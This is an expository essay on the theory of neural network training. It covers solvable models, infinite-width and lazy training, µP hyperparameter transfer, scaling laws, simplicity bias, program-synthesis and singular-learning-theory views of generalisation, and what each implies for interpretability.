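When the strong component reaches 90%, the weak one is still at 7%. Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the two learning times, from 2.4τ to 4.1τ if a0 is 0.0001. Stopping training at the right moment gives a network that has learned the strong components and almost none of the weak ones, which helps if the weak ones are mostly noise.

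The two networks can represent the same functions and see the same data, so the order of learning comes entirely from the hidden layer and how gradient descent acts on it. We can calculate that order without knowing what any neuron represents. The calculation is exact only under assumptions that no language model meets. Saxe and colleagues also compared their theory with a network that had a curved activation function, and cautioned that the result probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues cite several later studies in which ordinary networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones, though this agrees with the theory only in broad terms.

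### Infinitely wide networks

A different simplification keeps the nonlinear function and makes the hidden layers infinitely wide. The tangent kernel measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on another. It normally changes during training, so a network can't generally be treated as an ordinary kernel machine. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide network doesn't depend on its random starting weights and stays constant throughout training, so such a network can be treated as a kernel machine.

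A network's output can change substantially even when each neuron changes very little, because the small changes add up. Suppose the output is the sum of n neurons' contributions, divided by √n to keep it at a reasonable size. If every contribution changes by c in the useful direction, the output changes by n·c/√n, or √n·c. To move the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and approaches zero as n grows.

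With a frozen kernel K and a squared-error loss, the output on any input x follows

df(x)/dt = −Σi K(x, xi)·(f(xi) − yi),

where yi is the label of training example xi. We can solve this equation without training anything. If the network's output is 0 at the start, it ends up at

f(x) = Σi ai·K(x, xi),

with the coefficients ai chosen so that f fits every training label. This is kernel regression. The coefficients are the same for every test input, unlike those in Domingos's formula.

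Suppose two training examples have labels 1 and 0, and each has a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to the other. Fitting the labels requires 2a1 + a2 = 1 and a1 + 2a2 = 0, so a1 is 2/3 and a2 is −1/3. For a new input with a similarity of 1.5 to both examples, the trained network outputs 1.5 × 2/3 − 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5.

The equation also predicts the order of learning. In this example, the sum of the two errors shrinks as e^(−3t) and the difference between them as e^(−t), so after one unit of time, 5% of the sum and 37% of the difference remain. Jacot and colleagues suggest that these different speeds are why stopping training early can help. But the speeds depend only on the inputs and the kernel. A frozen kernel measures the similarity between inputs in the same way whatever the task, so the speeds would be the same for any labels. In the deep linear network, the labels helped to determine which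 component was learned first.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) use a linear approximation to describe the same limit. The weights of an infinitely wide network stay so close to their starting values that the output is almost a linear function of the weights, though still a nonlinear function of the input. They report excellent agreement between this approximation and networks of practical size. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can use the kernel and the structure of the data to predict how well such a network will do on new inputs for any given target function. Some recent studies suggest that language models stay close to this regime during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

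The limit leaves out feature learning. No hidden activation changes noticeably during training, so any useful feature must already be present in the random starting weights. InceptionV1's car detector could not have formed this way. Ordinary networks also often need fewer examples than the theory predicts.

### Lazy and rich training

The frozen kernel depends less on width than it first seemed. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that the kernel of almost any adjustable model stays frozen if the model's output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large number α. They named this behaviour lazy training. The opposite, in which the internal features change substantially, is now called rich training.

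A model with a single parameter shows the effect. Suppose h(w) = w² − 1, w starts at 1, where h is 0, and we train α·h to output 3. If α is 1, w moves from 1 to 2 and the slope of h doubles from 2 to 4. If α is 100, w moves only to 1.015 and the slope rises only to 2.03, so the tangent line at the starting point closely predicts the whole course of training.

Chizat and colleagues express this as a ratio,

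κ = (distance to the target × curvature) / slope²,

and training is lazy whenever κ is much smaller than 1. In the example, κ is 1.5 for α = 1 and 0.015 for α = 100. Very wide networks are lazy because the usual choice of starting weights makes κ small as they grow.

To test whether laziness could explain the success of real networks, they trained VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They raised α from 1 to 10 million. They subtracted the network's initial output so that it always started from zero, and divided the loss by α² to keep the runs comparable. Accuracy on new photographs fell considerably as α grew, then levelled off. They also trained wider networks at both extremes of α. In the lazy ones, they checked that each neuron was active on the same photographs after training as before.

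| Network | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Older methods that combine fixed random features reach 84.2% on the same task, so the lazy networks did worse than methods that don't learn features. But the gap in the table probably exaggerates the value of feature learning. The lazy networks classified only 61% and 55% of their own training photographs correctly, although they had more than enough parameters to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to parts of the task that the linear approximation learns extremely slowly. They mention a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, much better but still far from 90%.

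Simon and colleagues reproduce a related experiment that shows how individual neurons change during training. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a fixed network with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and turned until they pointed in the same directions as the fixed network's three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

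A theory that doesn't describe individual neurons can still predict whether studying them will help explain a network. In the rich version, inspecting the neurons would reveal the structure of the task. In the lazy version, it would reveal almost nothing, even though the network has learned, because each neuron's weights are still close to their random starting values.

### A learning rate that carries over

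Infinitely wide networks can also learn features if the output layer divides by the number of neurons, n, instead of √n. If each neuron's contribution changes by c, the output then changes by n·c/n, or c. To change the output by a given amount, each neuron therefore has to change by a fixed amount, however large n is. Working out the right scale for every layer led to one of the theory's few practical successes.

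The learning rate, or step size, is the most important of the hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. Finding a good one takes many trial runs, which nobody can afford for the largest models. Trying out rates on a small model doesn't help much if the best rate depends on size, and Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues found in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) that it does. In a standard image classifier, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest, or made training fail.

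They trace the problem to the first training step. Take a network with one input x, n hidden neurons without a nonlinear function, and one output. Let U be the list of weights into the neurons, each of size about 1, and V the list of weights out of them, each of size about 1/√n. The output is (V·U)x, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The output becomes

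(V·U + θ·U·U + θ·V·V + θ²·U·V)x.

U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1, so it is about n. The step therefore changes the output by roughly 256θx in a network of width 256 and 8,192θx in one of width 8,192.

Dividing the learning rate by n would stop this explosion, but U would then hardly change, and training would be lazy. Yang and Hu had already shown in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) that under the standard scheme an infinitely wide network can't learn features without its outputs blowing up. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation or µP, starts V smaller, at about 1/n per entry, and gives each layer its own learning rate. In this network, it divides the rate for V by n and multiplies the rate for U by n. The second and third terms above both become about θ, so the step changes the output by about 2θx at any width, and the entries of U still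 change substantially.

With µP, the best learning rate for a classifier of width 128 was also the best for one of width 8,192. Yang and colleagues then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training, and the larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. Some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the training runs. The learning-rate result is better evidence for the theory, because the classifiers differed only in width and in how their layers were scaled.

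Some settings don't carry over, including those for weight decay and other techniques that prevent overfitting. In experiments on transformers, settings did transfer between models of different depth and between training runs of different length, but the paper has no theory for this. Simon and colleagues add that the proof concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

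Many theorists suspect that networks of ordinary size are best understood as rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the discretisation hypothesis and say that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. On this view, finite size saves computing power but otherwise only makes a network worse. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would disprove the hypothesis.

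### How steep a valley gradient descent can stay in

The learning rate also predicts the shape of the loss around the weights. In a simple model, the loss is a valley, ½λz², where z is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η replaces z with (1 − ηλ)z. If η is 0.02 and λ is 90, each step multiplies z by −0.8, so the weights jump from side to side but settle. If λ is 110, each step multiplies z by −1.2 and the jumps get larger. The jumps stop shrinking when λ reaches 2/η, which here is 100.

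Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when every step uses the whole training set, the curvature in the steepest direction usually rises to this boundary, about 2/η, and then stays there. Halving the learning rate η doubles this level. Later work showed that the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. This can happen because the valley in a real network isn't a perfect parabola.

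This result lets a researcher predict a property of a network with millions of weights from one number. But theorists understand why the curvature stops rising much better than why it rises, and they don't know how this behavior affects the features a network learns.

### Scaling laws

The simplest model of a neural network ignores even the training process. A scaling law predicts the loss on new data from the amount of computing power, the amount of data and the size of the network. For size, when the other two aren't the bottleneck, it has the form

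L(N) = A / N^p,

where N is the number of parameters and A and p are constants that researchers fit to smaller models.

Suppose a language model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 3.37 and one with 100 million has a loss of 2.83. The tenfold increase multiplied the loss by 0.84, which corresponds to an exponent of p = 0.076, the value Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. If the law holds, each further tenfold increase also multiplies the loss by 0.84, so a model with 1 billion parameters should reach 2.38 and one with 10 billion should reach 2.00. Since the loss is the average negative log probability of the correct token, the typical probability of that token should rise from about 9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in the 10-billion-parameter model.

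The extrapolation depends on the formula. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and later versions add a constant floor:

L(N) = E + A / N^p

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of about 1.7 for their data. With this floor and the same two measurements, the part of the loss above the floor falls from 1.67 to 1.13, or by about a third.

| Parameters | Loss without a floor | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
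|---|---|---|
| 10 million (measured) | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| 100 million (measured) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 billion (predicted) | 2.38 | 2.46 |
| 10 billion (predicted) | 2.00 | 2.22 |

The two formulas give identical values for the models we have, but their predictions differ more the further we extrapolate. Researchers fit scaling laws to many models instead of two, and have found that the loss follows such curves closely within a family of similar architectures.

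The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of particular abilities. A fall of 0.01 could come from a fall of 0.01 on every token or from a fall of 1 on one token in a hundred. If those one in a hundred were the answers to calculations, the model might have learned arithmetic, but the scaling law would look the same in both cases.

An ability may seem to arrive suddenly even when we know how the loss changes on the relevant tokens. Suppose a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each right 99% of the time completes it in about 61%. The average loss on these tokens may have fallen smoothly from 0.11 to 0.01 over several generations of models, while the score on the task rose from almost zero to more than half. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued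 in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities result from the choice of score.

Scaling laws also don't explain their own constants. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict the exponent p from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions in which the data vary, a power law in how often different skills are needed, and superposition. The superposition explanation would derive an aggregate law from how a network stores its features, so a theory of averages may have to draw on the study of the network's parts.

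### Whether different networks end up alike

A general theory is easier to find if different networks end up in similar states. Some of the evidence that they do concerns only their outputs. Diffusion models, for example, turn random noise into pictures. Simon and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which diffusion models with quite different architectures, one of them a transformer, produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Countless functions could turn noise into plausible pictures, so the data and the training must have strongly favoured one of them.

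In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the bolder proposal that as networks improve, their internal representations converge, even between models trained on text and models trained on images. They called the end point a "Platonic" representation, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. To test this, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. This avoids comparing individual neurons, which wouldn't work because the networks have different numbers of them and no neuron in one corresponds to a given neuron in the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those in the vision models. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was high.

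Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in a 2026 study that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. For example, two networks might each place six items on a line.

| | Cat, dog | Car, lorry | Oak, pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 30, 31 |
| Network 2 | 0, 1 | 30, 31 | 10, 11 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a measure based on nearest neighbours gives perfect agreement. But the first network places animals closer to vehicles than to trees, and the second does the opposite, so a measure that compares all the distances would show a considerable difference. Both measures are correct, but neither establishes whether the networks represent the world in the same way in general.

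Researchers who make this claim therefore need to state what converges. Simon and colleagues list how to measure convergence, and which networks it holds for, among the open problems of learning mechanics. They think the most likely cause of any convergence is structure in the data that all the networks share. If so, a theory of learning will also need a theory of data, which hardly exists.

### What the theory leaves to others

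Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics has no way of dealing with meaning. It can describe how fast a component of a task grows, but not what the component represents, such as the difference between plants and animals. They doubt that mathematics alone could ever do this. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, and they say people invented deep learning because of this difficulty.

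Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Each describes the same system at a different level. I find the comparison helpful as long as we remember that the theory is far from finished. Theorists have solved a few models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but no general framework covers them, and a theory of a whole language model is much further off. A reviewer in *Quick paper review* recommends the paper to interpretability researchers but considers present work less useful than Simon and colleagues do.

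Simon and colleagues expect theories of training and interpretability research to help each other. Interpretability researchers assume that features are directions, that only a few of them matter for any one input, and that a circuit occupies a limited part of the network. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold and derive them from the data and the training rule. Researchers would then have a reason other than convenience to choose between linear and flexible maps, a choice that Sutter and colleagues could not justify formally. Interpretability researchers, in turn, supply phenomena that need explaining, and theorists have already worked on several of them.

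Nanda and colleagues studied the activations of a small network trained on modular addition and found that it computes with sines and cosines. No theory that describes only averages over neurons would have led them to look for these features. Theorists have since studied why training produces such features on tasks of this kind. Their results could help us predict which other networks are likely to use the same method, which we can't learn from taking one network apart.

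## Learning as a preference for simple functions and programs

A theory of training should also explain why training so often finds a function that works on new data, when many other functions fit the training examples equally well. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that limits on the functions a network can represent can't fully explain this.

### Networks that can fit random labels

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" describes an experiment in which image classifiers were trained on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, first with the real labels and then again with labels drawn at random. A frog might now be labelled "lorry", and no rule connected the pictures with their labels. A small version of the Inception network still learned the assigned label of every training photograph, but on new photographs it scored about 10%, the same as guessing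 among the ten classes. When trained with the real labels, it scored about 86% on new photographs, even without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting.

Classical theory relies on limited capacity. If a model could not have fitted most labellings of the examples but does fit the real one, it has probably found a genuine pattern. That reasoning fails for a network that can fit any labelling, and a network needs surprisingly few weights to do so. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, while their Inception network had more than 1.6 million.

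Both runs used the same architecture and training method, so the difference must come from the labels. A popular explanation is that training favours simple functions. A fairly simple function can fit most of the real labels, but the network can fit random labels only by memorising them.

### Drawing weights at random

One way to look for such a preference is to choose the weights at random, without training, and see which functions result. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 if w·x + b is above zero and 0 otherwise can compute four functions when its input x is always 0 or 1. The table gives the probability of each function when w and b are drawn from bell curves centred on zero.

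| Outputs for x = 0 and x = 1 | w and b equally spread | w spread ten times as widely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 37.5% | 26.6% |
| 1 and 1 | 37.5% | 26.6% |
| 0 and 1 | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| 1 and 0 | 12.5% | 23.4% |

In the middle column, each constant function is three times as likely as each of the others. Both outputs depend on b, so they tend to agree. In the last column, where w is usually much larger than b, this preference nearly disappears.

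In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew ten billion random sets of weights for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, a number with 39 digits. Some functions came up again and again, though we would not expect to see any function twice if all were equally likely. The functions that recurred were simple, as measured by how well a compression algorithm could shorten the list of 128 outputs.

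This doesn't yet show that trained networks have the same preference. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues compared two ways of finding a function that fits a set of images. They trained many copies of a network by gradient descent, then estimated mathematically what they would get by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit, which would take too long to do directly. The two methods tended to produce largely the same functions, with similar probabilities. Most of the preference therefore seems to come from how functions are spread over the possible weights, rather than from gradient descent.

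Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested whether this preference helps networks generalise. If a network is trained on half of the 128 inputs, 2^64 functions fit that half perfectly, and one picked uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the other half. They used networks whose preference for simple functions weakens as the initial weights get larger, much as in the last column of the table. On simple target functions, networks with a weaker preference generalised worse. On complex targets, all the networks did badly, so the preference helps only when the target is simple.

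### An old explanation

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in a 2025 paper that none of this is mysterious or special to neural networks. One example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150, fitted with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but it also gives a sensible fit to simple data, because it uses high powers only when lower ones aren't enough. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, which favors simpler solutions that fit the data without restricting which functions the model can represent.

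An old statistical bound explains why this works. Choose a code for describing functions before seeing the data, and let K be the length in bits of the description of the learned function. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on the n training examples + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. At that length the square root is more than 1, so the bound does not limit the error rate. If the learned function can be described in 5,000 bits and makes no mistakes in training, the bound limits its error rate on new photographs to about 19%. The formula does not include the number of other functions the network could have learned.

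Wilson does regard some things as distinctive of neural networks, including how they learn their own representations. The bound guarantees good performance if training finds a function with a short description, but it doesn't explain why training would find one.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff applied the preference for short descriptions to all possible computer programs. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every program as a possible explanation of the data and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. It discards programs that contradict the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

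Suppose the data so far are 01010101. In some programming language, "repeat 01 forever" might take 20 bits, and "write 01 four times, then only 1s" might take 30. Both programs fit the data, but the first is 10 bits shorter, so it gets 2^10 (1,024) times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the method would assign a probability of 99.9% to the next digit being 0.

Over a sequence of any length, the method's total loss exceeds that of any other predictor that a computer can run by at most 0.693 times the length of that predictor's program in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess is at most 693 in total, or 0.0007 per digit over a million digits. But nobody can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify them all. Even versions that avoid this problem take exponential time.

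### Deep learning as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes that deep learning succeeds because it does something similar with a feasible amount of computation, using gradient descent to find simple programs that explain the data. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. Furman says the idea is widespread at leading AI companies and claims no credit for it.

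The direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, such as the one that adds numbers on a circle and the classifier that builds a car detector from detectors for windows and wheels. Furman concedes that such clear results are rare. Most of what researchers find inside networks is messy, but Furman does not count this against the hypothesis, because Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor also gave messy results, although the chip certainly runs programs. This reply is reasonable, but if clear circuits support the hypothesis and messy ones don't count against it, looking inside networks can never refute it. The case for the hypothesis therefore has to depend more on the indirect evidence.

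One indirect argument concerns the number of parameters. In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved a lower limit that applies to neural networks and to many other methods. To approximate every function of a certain smoothness r in d dimensions with an error of at most ε, a method needs roughly

ε^(−d/r)

parameters or more. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, that is 100,000 parameters for ten dimensions and 10^50 for a hundred. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and networks classify them with a few million parameters, so the functions they learn can't be typical smooth functions.

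Like Poggio, Furman thinks that these functions are built up from simpler ones, so that a short sequence of steps can compute them. Networks can represent such functions with few neurons. The second hidden neuron of the adding network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is already an "and" gate for inputs of 0 and 1, and other logic gates are as easy to build. A circuit with a thousand gates therefore needs only a few thousand neurons. Functions that deep networks represent with far fewer neurons than shallow ones, such as the zigzag, also tend to be computed step by step. Furman acknowledges that this doesn't prove that real tasks have the same structure.

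The random labels also support this idea, because a search that prefers simple programs would find a short program for the real labels and something like a lookup table for the random ones. Larger networks would do better because they offer more programs, while the preference for simple ones prevents overfitting. Furman also points out that different networks often develop similar representations, as they would if they were all finding the same few good programs. How much they agree, though, depends on how researchers measure it.

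Wilson's polynomial explains the random-label experiment equally well, since it can also fit noise but gives a simple function when one fits the data. Nobody would say that it searches for programs, so the experiment is evidence for a preference for simplicity of some kind, but not for programs in particular. The circuits that researchers have found in neural networks are better evidence of a preference for programs.

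### What counts as a program

Readers of Furman's post disagreed about the word "program". One pointed out that a network's weights, together with the code that runs them, already form a program. All networks with the same architecture have programs of the same length, so training can't be choosing short ones. The reader suggested that Furman meant simple functions, since a lookup table and the circular method of addition do equally well on new inputs if they compute the same function.

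Furman replied that a network can also be described at a level between its weights and the function it computes. Every setting of the switches on a reconfigurable chip takes the same number of bits to write down, but some settings produce a large circuit and others a small one that leaves most of the chip unused. Likewise, a network may contain a much simpler "effective program" than its size suggests. This matters for training because two networks that compute the same function can have different gradients and change in different ways. The reader accepted this but maintained that a claim about generalisation is a claim about the function.

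The reader then asked whether Furman meant something like drawing weights at random, with each function weighted by how often it appears. This is very close to what Valle-Pérez and Mingard measured. Furman thought this idea might be 80% of the explanation.

Another commenter, who had trained in a program synthesis lab, objected that "program synthesis" already refers to practical methods for generating programs from specifications. They also found the hypothesis itself almost too obvious to state, and asked what else networks could be doing. They expected trained networks to be about as modular as living things, with separate parts but also much strange coupling between them. If so, we learn little about how easy a network will be to understand by calling it a program.

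### The gaps in the hypothesis

Furman describes two unsolved problems with the hypothesis. The first is how to determine which program a given set of weights implements, which is difficult because programs are discrete while weights vary continuously. In the three-neuron network for exclusive-or, for example, the neuron ReLU(−s) contributes to the output with a weight of 2. If we gradually reduce that weight, the network has lost a step once the weight reaches 0. But the network behaves almost exactly the same at 0.001 as at 0, so there is no natural point at which one program turns into the other.

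The second problem is how gradient descent could find simple programs quickly when every known way of searching for them takes exponential time. Furman speculates that programs with parts in common lie close together in the space of weights, so that training can build complex programs out of simpler ones in small steps, but nobody has made this idea precise.

Gradient descent can't learn some simple programs in a reasonable time. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the key. If gradient descent could learn such functions quickly, it could break modern encryption. Solomonoff induction would find the program after relatively few examples. Sparse parity, which extends exclusive-or to long strings, is a less extreme case. According to a commenter, networks need around n^k steps to learn it if k of the n positions matter, which is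 close to the best any method can do. With 50 positions, that means 125,000 steps for k = 3 but about 98 quadrillion for k = 10, although the second program is hardly longer than the first.

Another example in the comments combines several easy image problems into one question about whether the number of positive answers is odd. Training fails once there are about four images if the data include only the combined answer, but it works with up to 20 if they also include the answer for each image. Training therefore favors short programs it can reach through intermediate steps that already lower the loss. This agrees with Furman's speculation but departs considerably from Solomonoff's ideal.

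### If networks are circuits, can anyone read them?

Cole Wyeth starts from a similar view but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. Wyeth holds that trained networks are Boolean circuits, or arrangements of simple logic gates, and that their continuous numbers matter only for training, because gradient descent needs to make small adjustments. As evidence, Wyeth notes that networks still work well when engineers store their weights at much lower precision.

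Wyeth compares gradient descent to a blind sculptor who pushes clay into shape without knowing what the finished piece will be. Gradient descent follows one simple rule, but the networks it produces need not be simple or alike. Two trained networks may contain quite different circuits, so Wyeth sees little point in looking for a general method of understanding all of them.

Mathematicians believe that many problems require very large circuits. But after decades of work, they have not proved that any explicit problem in NP, a class that includes most familiar search puzzles, needs a number of gates that grows faster than in proportion to the size of the input. Wyeth infers that people are bad at reasoning about circuits, and that there may be good circuits nobody is clever enough to find.

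This is a good reason to doubt that any method could explain every possible circuit, but it is weaker evidence about a particular trained network. To prove a lower limit, a mathematician has to rule out all small circuits at once, whereas an interpretability researcher has one circuit and can experiment on it. For example, researchers worked out how a sparse model closes its brackets and predicted its mistakes. Wyeth similarly recommends that researchers pick single models that do something impressive and reverse engineer only the parts that reason or plan.

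### Singular learning theory

If training prefers simplicity, a theory should predict how much accuracy training will give up for simplicity. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory quantifies this trade-off for an idealised learner that starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as examples arrive.

Consider a small region of weights around one solution. After n examples, the learner's preference for that region depends on

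F = n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the average loss of the solution and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The formula leaves out smaller terms. The learner favours the region with the lowest F.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we require the loss to be closer to its minimum. The volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε falls. Suppose the loss rises from its minimum as w² for one solution and as w⁴ for another. When ε is 0.0001, w can be up to 0.01 from its best value in the first case and up to 0.1 in the second, so the second solution has ten times as many good weights. λ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. In an ordinary statistical model, where each of d parameters has its own effect, λ is d/2.

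Neural networks often have a much lower λ than their size suggests. In the three-neuron network, once the neuron ReLU(−s) has an outgoing weight of 0, we can change its incoming weights without affecting the output. A region of weights then implements the same smaller network. Simple solutions tend to leave many weights free in this way, so they occupy more of the weight space. Simple functions come up more often when we draw weights at random for the same reason.

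To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50.

| Number of examples | F for the simple solution | F for the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 435 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 |

The simple solution is more probable until there are about 48,600 examples, even though it fits the data less well. A difference of 1 in F multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the difference of 314 at 10,000 examples makes the simple solution more than 10^136 times as probable. The accurate solution eventually becomes more probable because n grows faster than log n. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is always more probable, which may partly explain why the small adding network eventually replaced its memorised answers with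 the circular method.

Real training uses gradient descent, which is not Bayesian. It follows one path through the weights and never compares the volumes of two regions. Furman suggests that it may still end up with a similar preference, because gradients are close to zero where many weights have no effect, so training tends to get stuck there. It is not yet known whether this reproduces the trade-off in the table, and the pseudorandom functions show that Bayesian learning and gradient descent can differ completely.

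### How data shape what a network learns

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to argue that researchers need to understand how patterns in the data produce structures inside a network. Two networks can agree on the training data and differ on new inputs, as the adding and comparing networks for exclusive-or do, so testing them on familiar inputs isn't enough.

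The order in which networks learn is some evidence that data shape their internal structure. Deep linear networks learn the strongest components of a task first. Small language models similarly start with which word tends to follow which, then learn longer phrases, and only later form induction heads and learn to match nested brackets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the learned structure to be less tidy than ordinary software, and describe it as resembling a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb.

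Their main concern is AI alignment, the problem of making a system try to do what people want. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, for example by adding examples of good behaviour or people's ratings of answers. Suppose the intended behaviour is the complex solution in the table, and the simple solution is a crude rule that gets most cases right. The intended behaviour has the lower loss, yet the idealised learner would choose the crude rule at 10,000 examples. So even data that specify the right behaviour perfectly might not be enough to produce it.

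To apply this to real networks, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that training for longer is like giving the Bayesian learner more examples, so a network might use the crude solution for part of its training and then stop using it. They say this is a hypothesis. The theory has helped guide experiments on small models, but nobody has measured the loss and λ of two rival solutions in a large language model and shown that training led to one rather than the other for the reason the theory gives.

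### Simplicity depends on the architecture

Every argument so far depends on what counts as simple, a problem that a commenter on Furman's post called "radically tricky". A programming language could have a one-letter command for a very complicated function, and the function would be simple in that language. Solomonoff's guarantee still holds in a different language, because a program that translates between the two adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.

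A neural network's architecture plays the role of the language. In 2024 Damien Teney and colleagues examined the functions that networks with random weights compute, and found that a preference for simple ones comes from particular components, such as ReLU, and is not a general property of neural networks. Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten makes its output ten times as large but keeps its shape, whereas a sine would oscillate ten times as fast. Random ReLU networks therefore stay simple when their weights grow, while networks with some other activation functions become more complex. The researchers could build networks that preferred almost any level of complexity.

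In a 2025 study, Teney and colleagues searched for the best activation function for each of several tasks. On images, they found a function very close to ReLU. On spreadsheet-like data and on some tasks where networks show delayed generalisation, they found functions that favour more complexity and perform better. Decision trees often beat ordinary networks on spreadsheet-like data, and the networks' excessive preference for simple functions may be one reason.

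A network still generalises when its preferences suit the task, so these results don't overturn the basic explanation. But they make it less universal than Furman's comparison with Solomonoff suggests. Engineers chose ReLU and similar components because these components worked on the problems people cared about, and that choice must explain some of the agreement between networks and the world.

### Solutions that just happen to work

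In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram doubts that training finds orderly programs. A preference for simple programs would seem to make networks easier to understand. He replaces the network with a grid of cells, each black or white. A cell's colour depends on the cells next to it in the row above, by one of two rules, such as "and" and exclusive-or. The choice of rule for each cell is the equivalent of the weights. To train the grid, a program changes the rule for a randomly chosen cell and keeps the change unless the result gets worse.

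This simple method works. One grid learned to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 30 rows, and another learned to approximate a step-shaped function after 50,000 random changes. But the solutions look jumbled. A person could easily design a pattern that lasts exactly 50 rows by placing a single cell of the second rule in the right spot. Training rarely found this solution and usually produced complicated behaviour that happened to last 50 rows. Wolfram also used ordinary engineering methods to build grids that compute logical functions. These were easy to follow but larger than the ones found by training. The smallest possible grids were as hard to follow as the trained ones.

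Wolfram explains this with computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to predict its outcome than to run every step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without going through each day, but Wolfram thinks many very simple programs allow no such shortcut. In his view, training picks out pieces of irreducible behaviour that happen to perform the task, and in general the only explanation of how the result works will be a record of its steps.

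The small grids show that a short program need not be readable, which is a useful warning for Furman. The wider conclusion is harder to draw, because Wolfram judges the grids irreducible largely from how they look, and a circuit that looks random may still have a short explanation that nobody has noticed. The grids also learned by random changes with nothing to favour simple solutions, whereas the network that learned modular addition was trained with a penalty on large weights. That network's weights also looked random until Nanda and colleagues worked out the formula. This case shows that some networks have a short explanation, though not that most do.

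Wolfram also notes that even irreducible systems always contain pockets of regularity, such as the smooth loss curves during training. It remains uncertain whether these pockets will include anything people want to know about how a network processes information.

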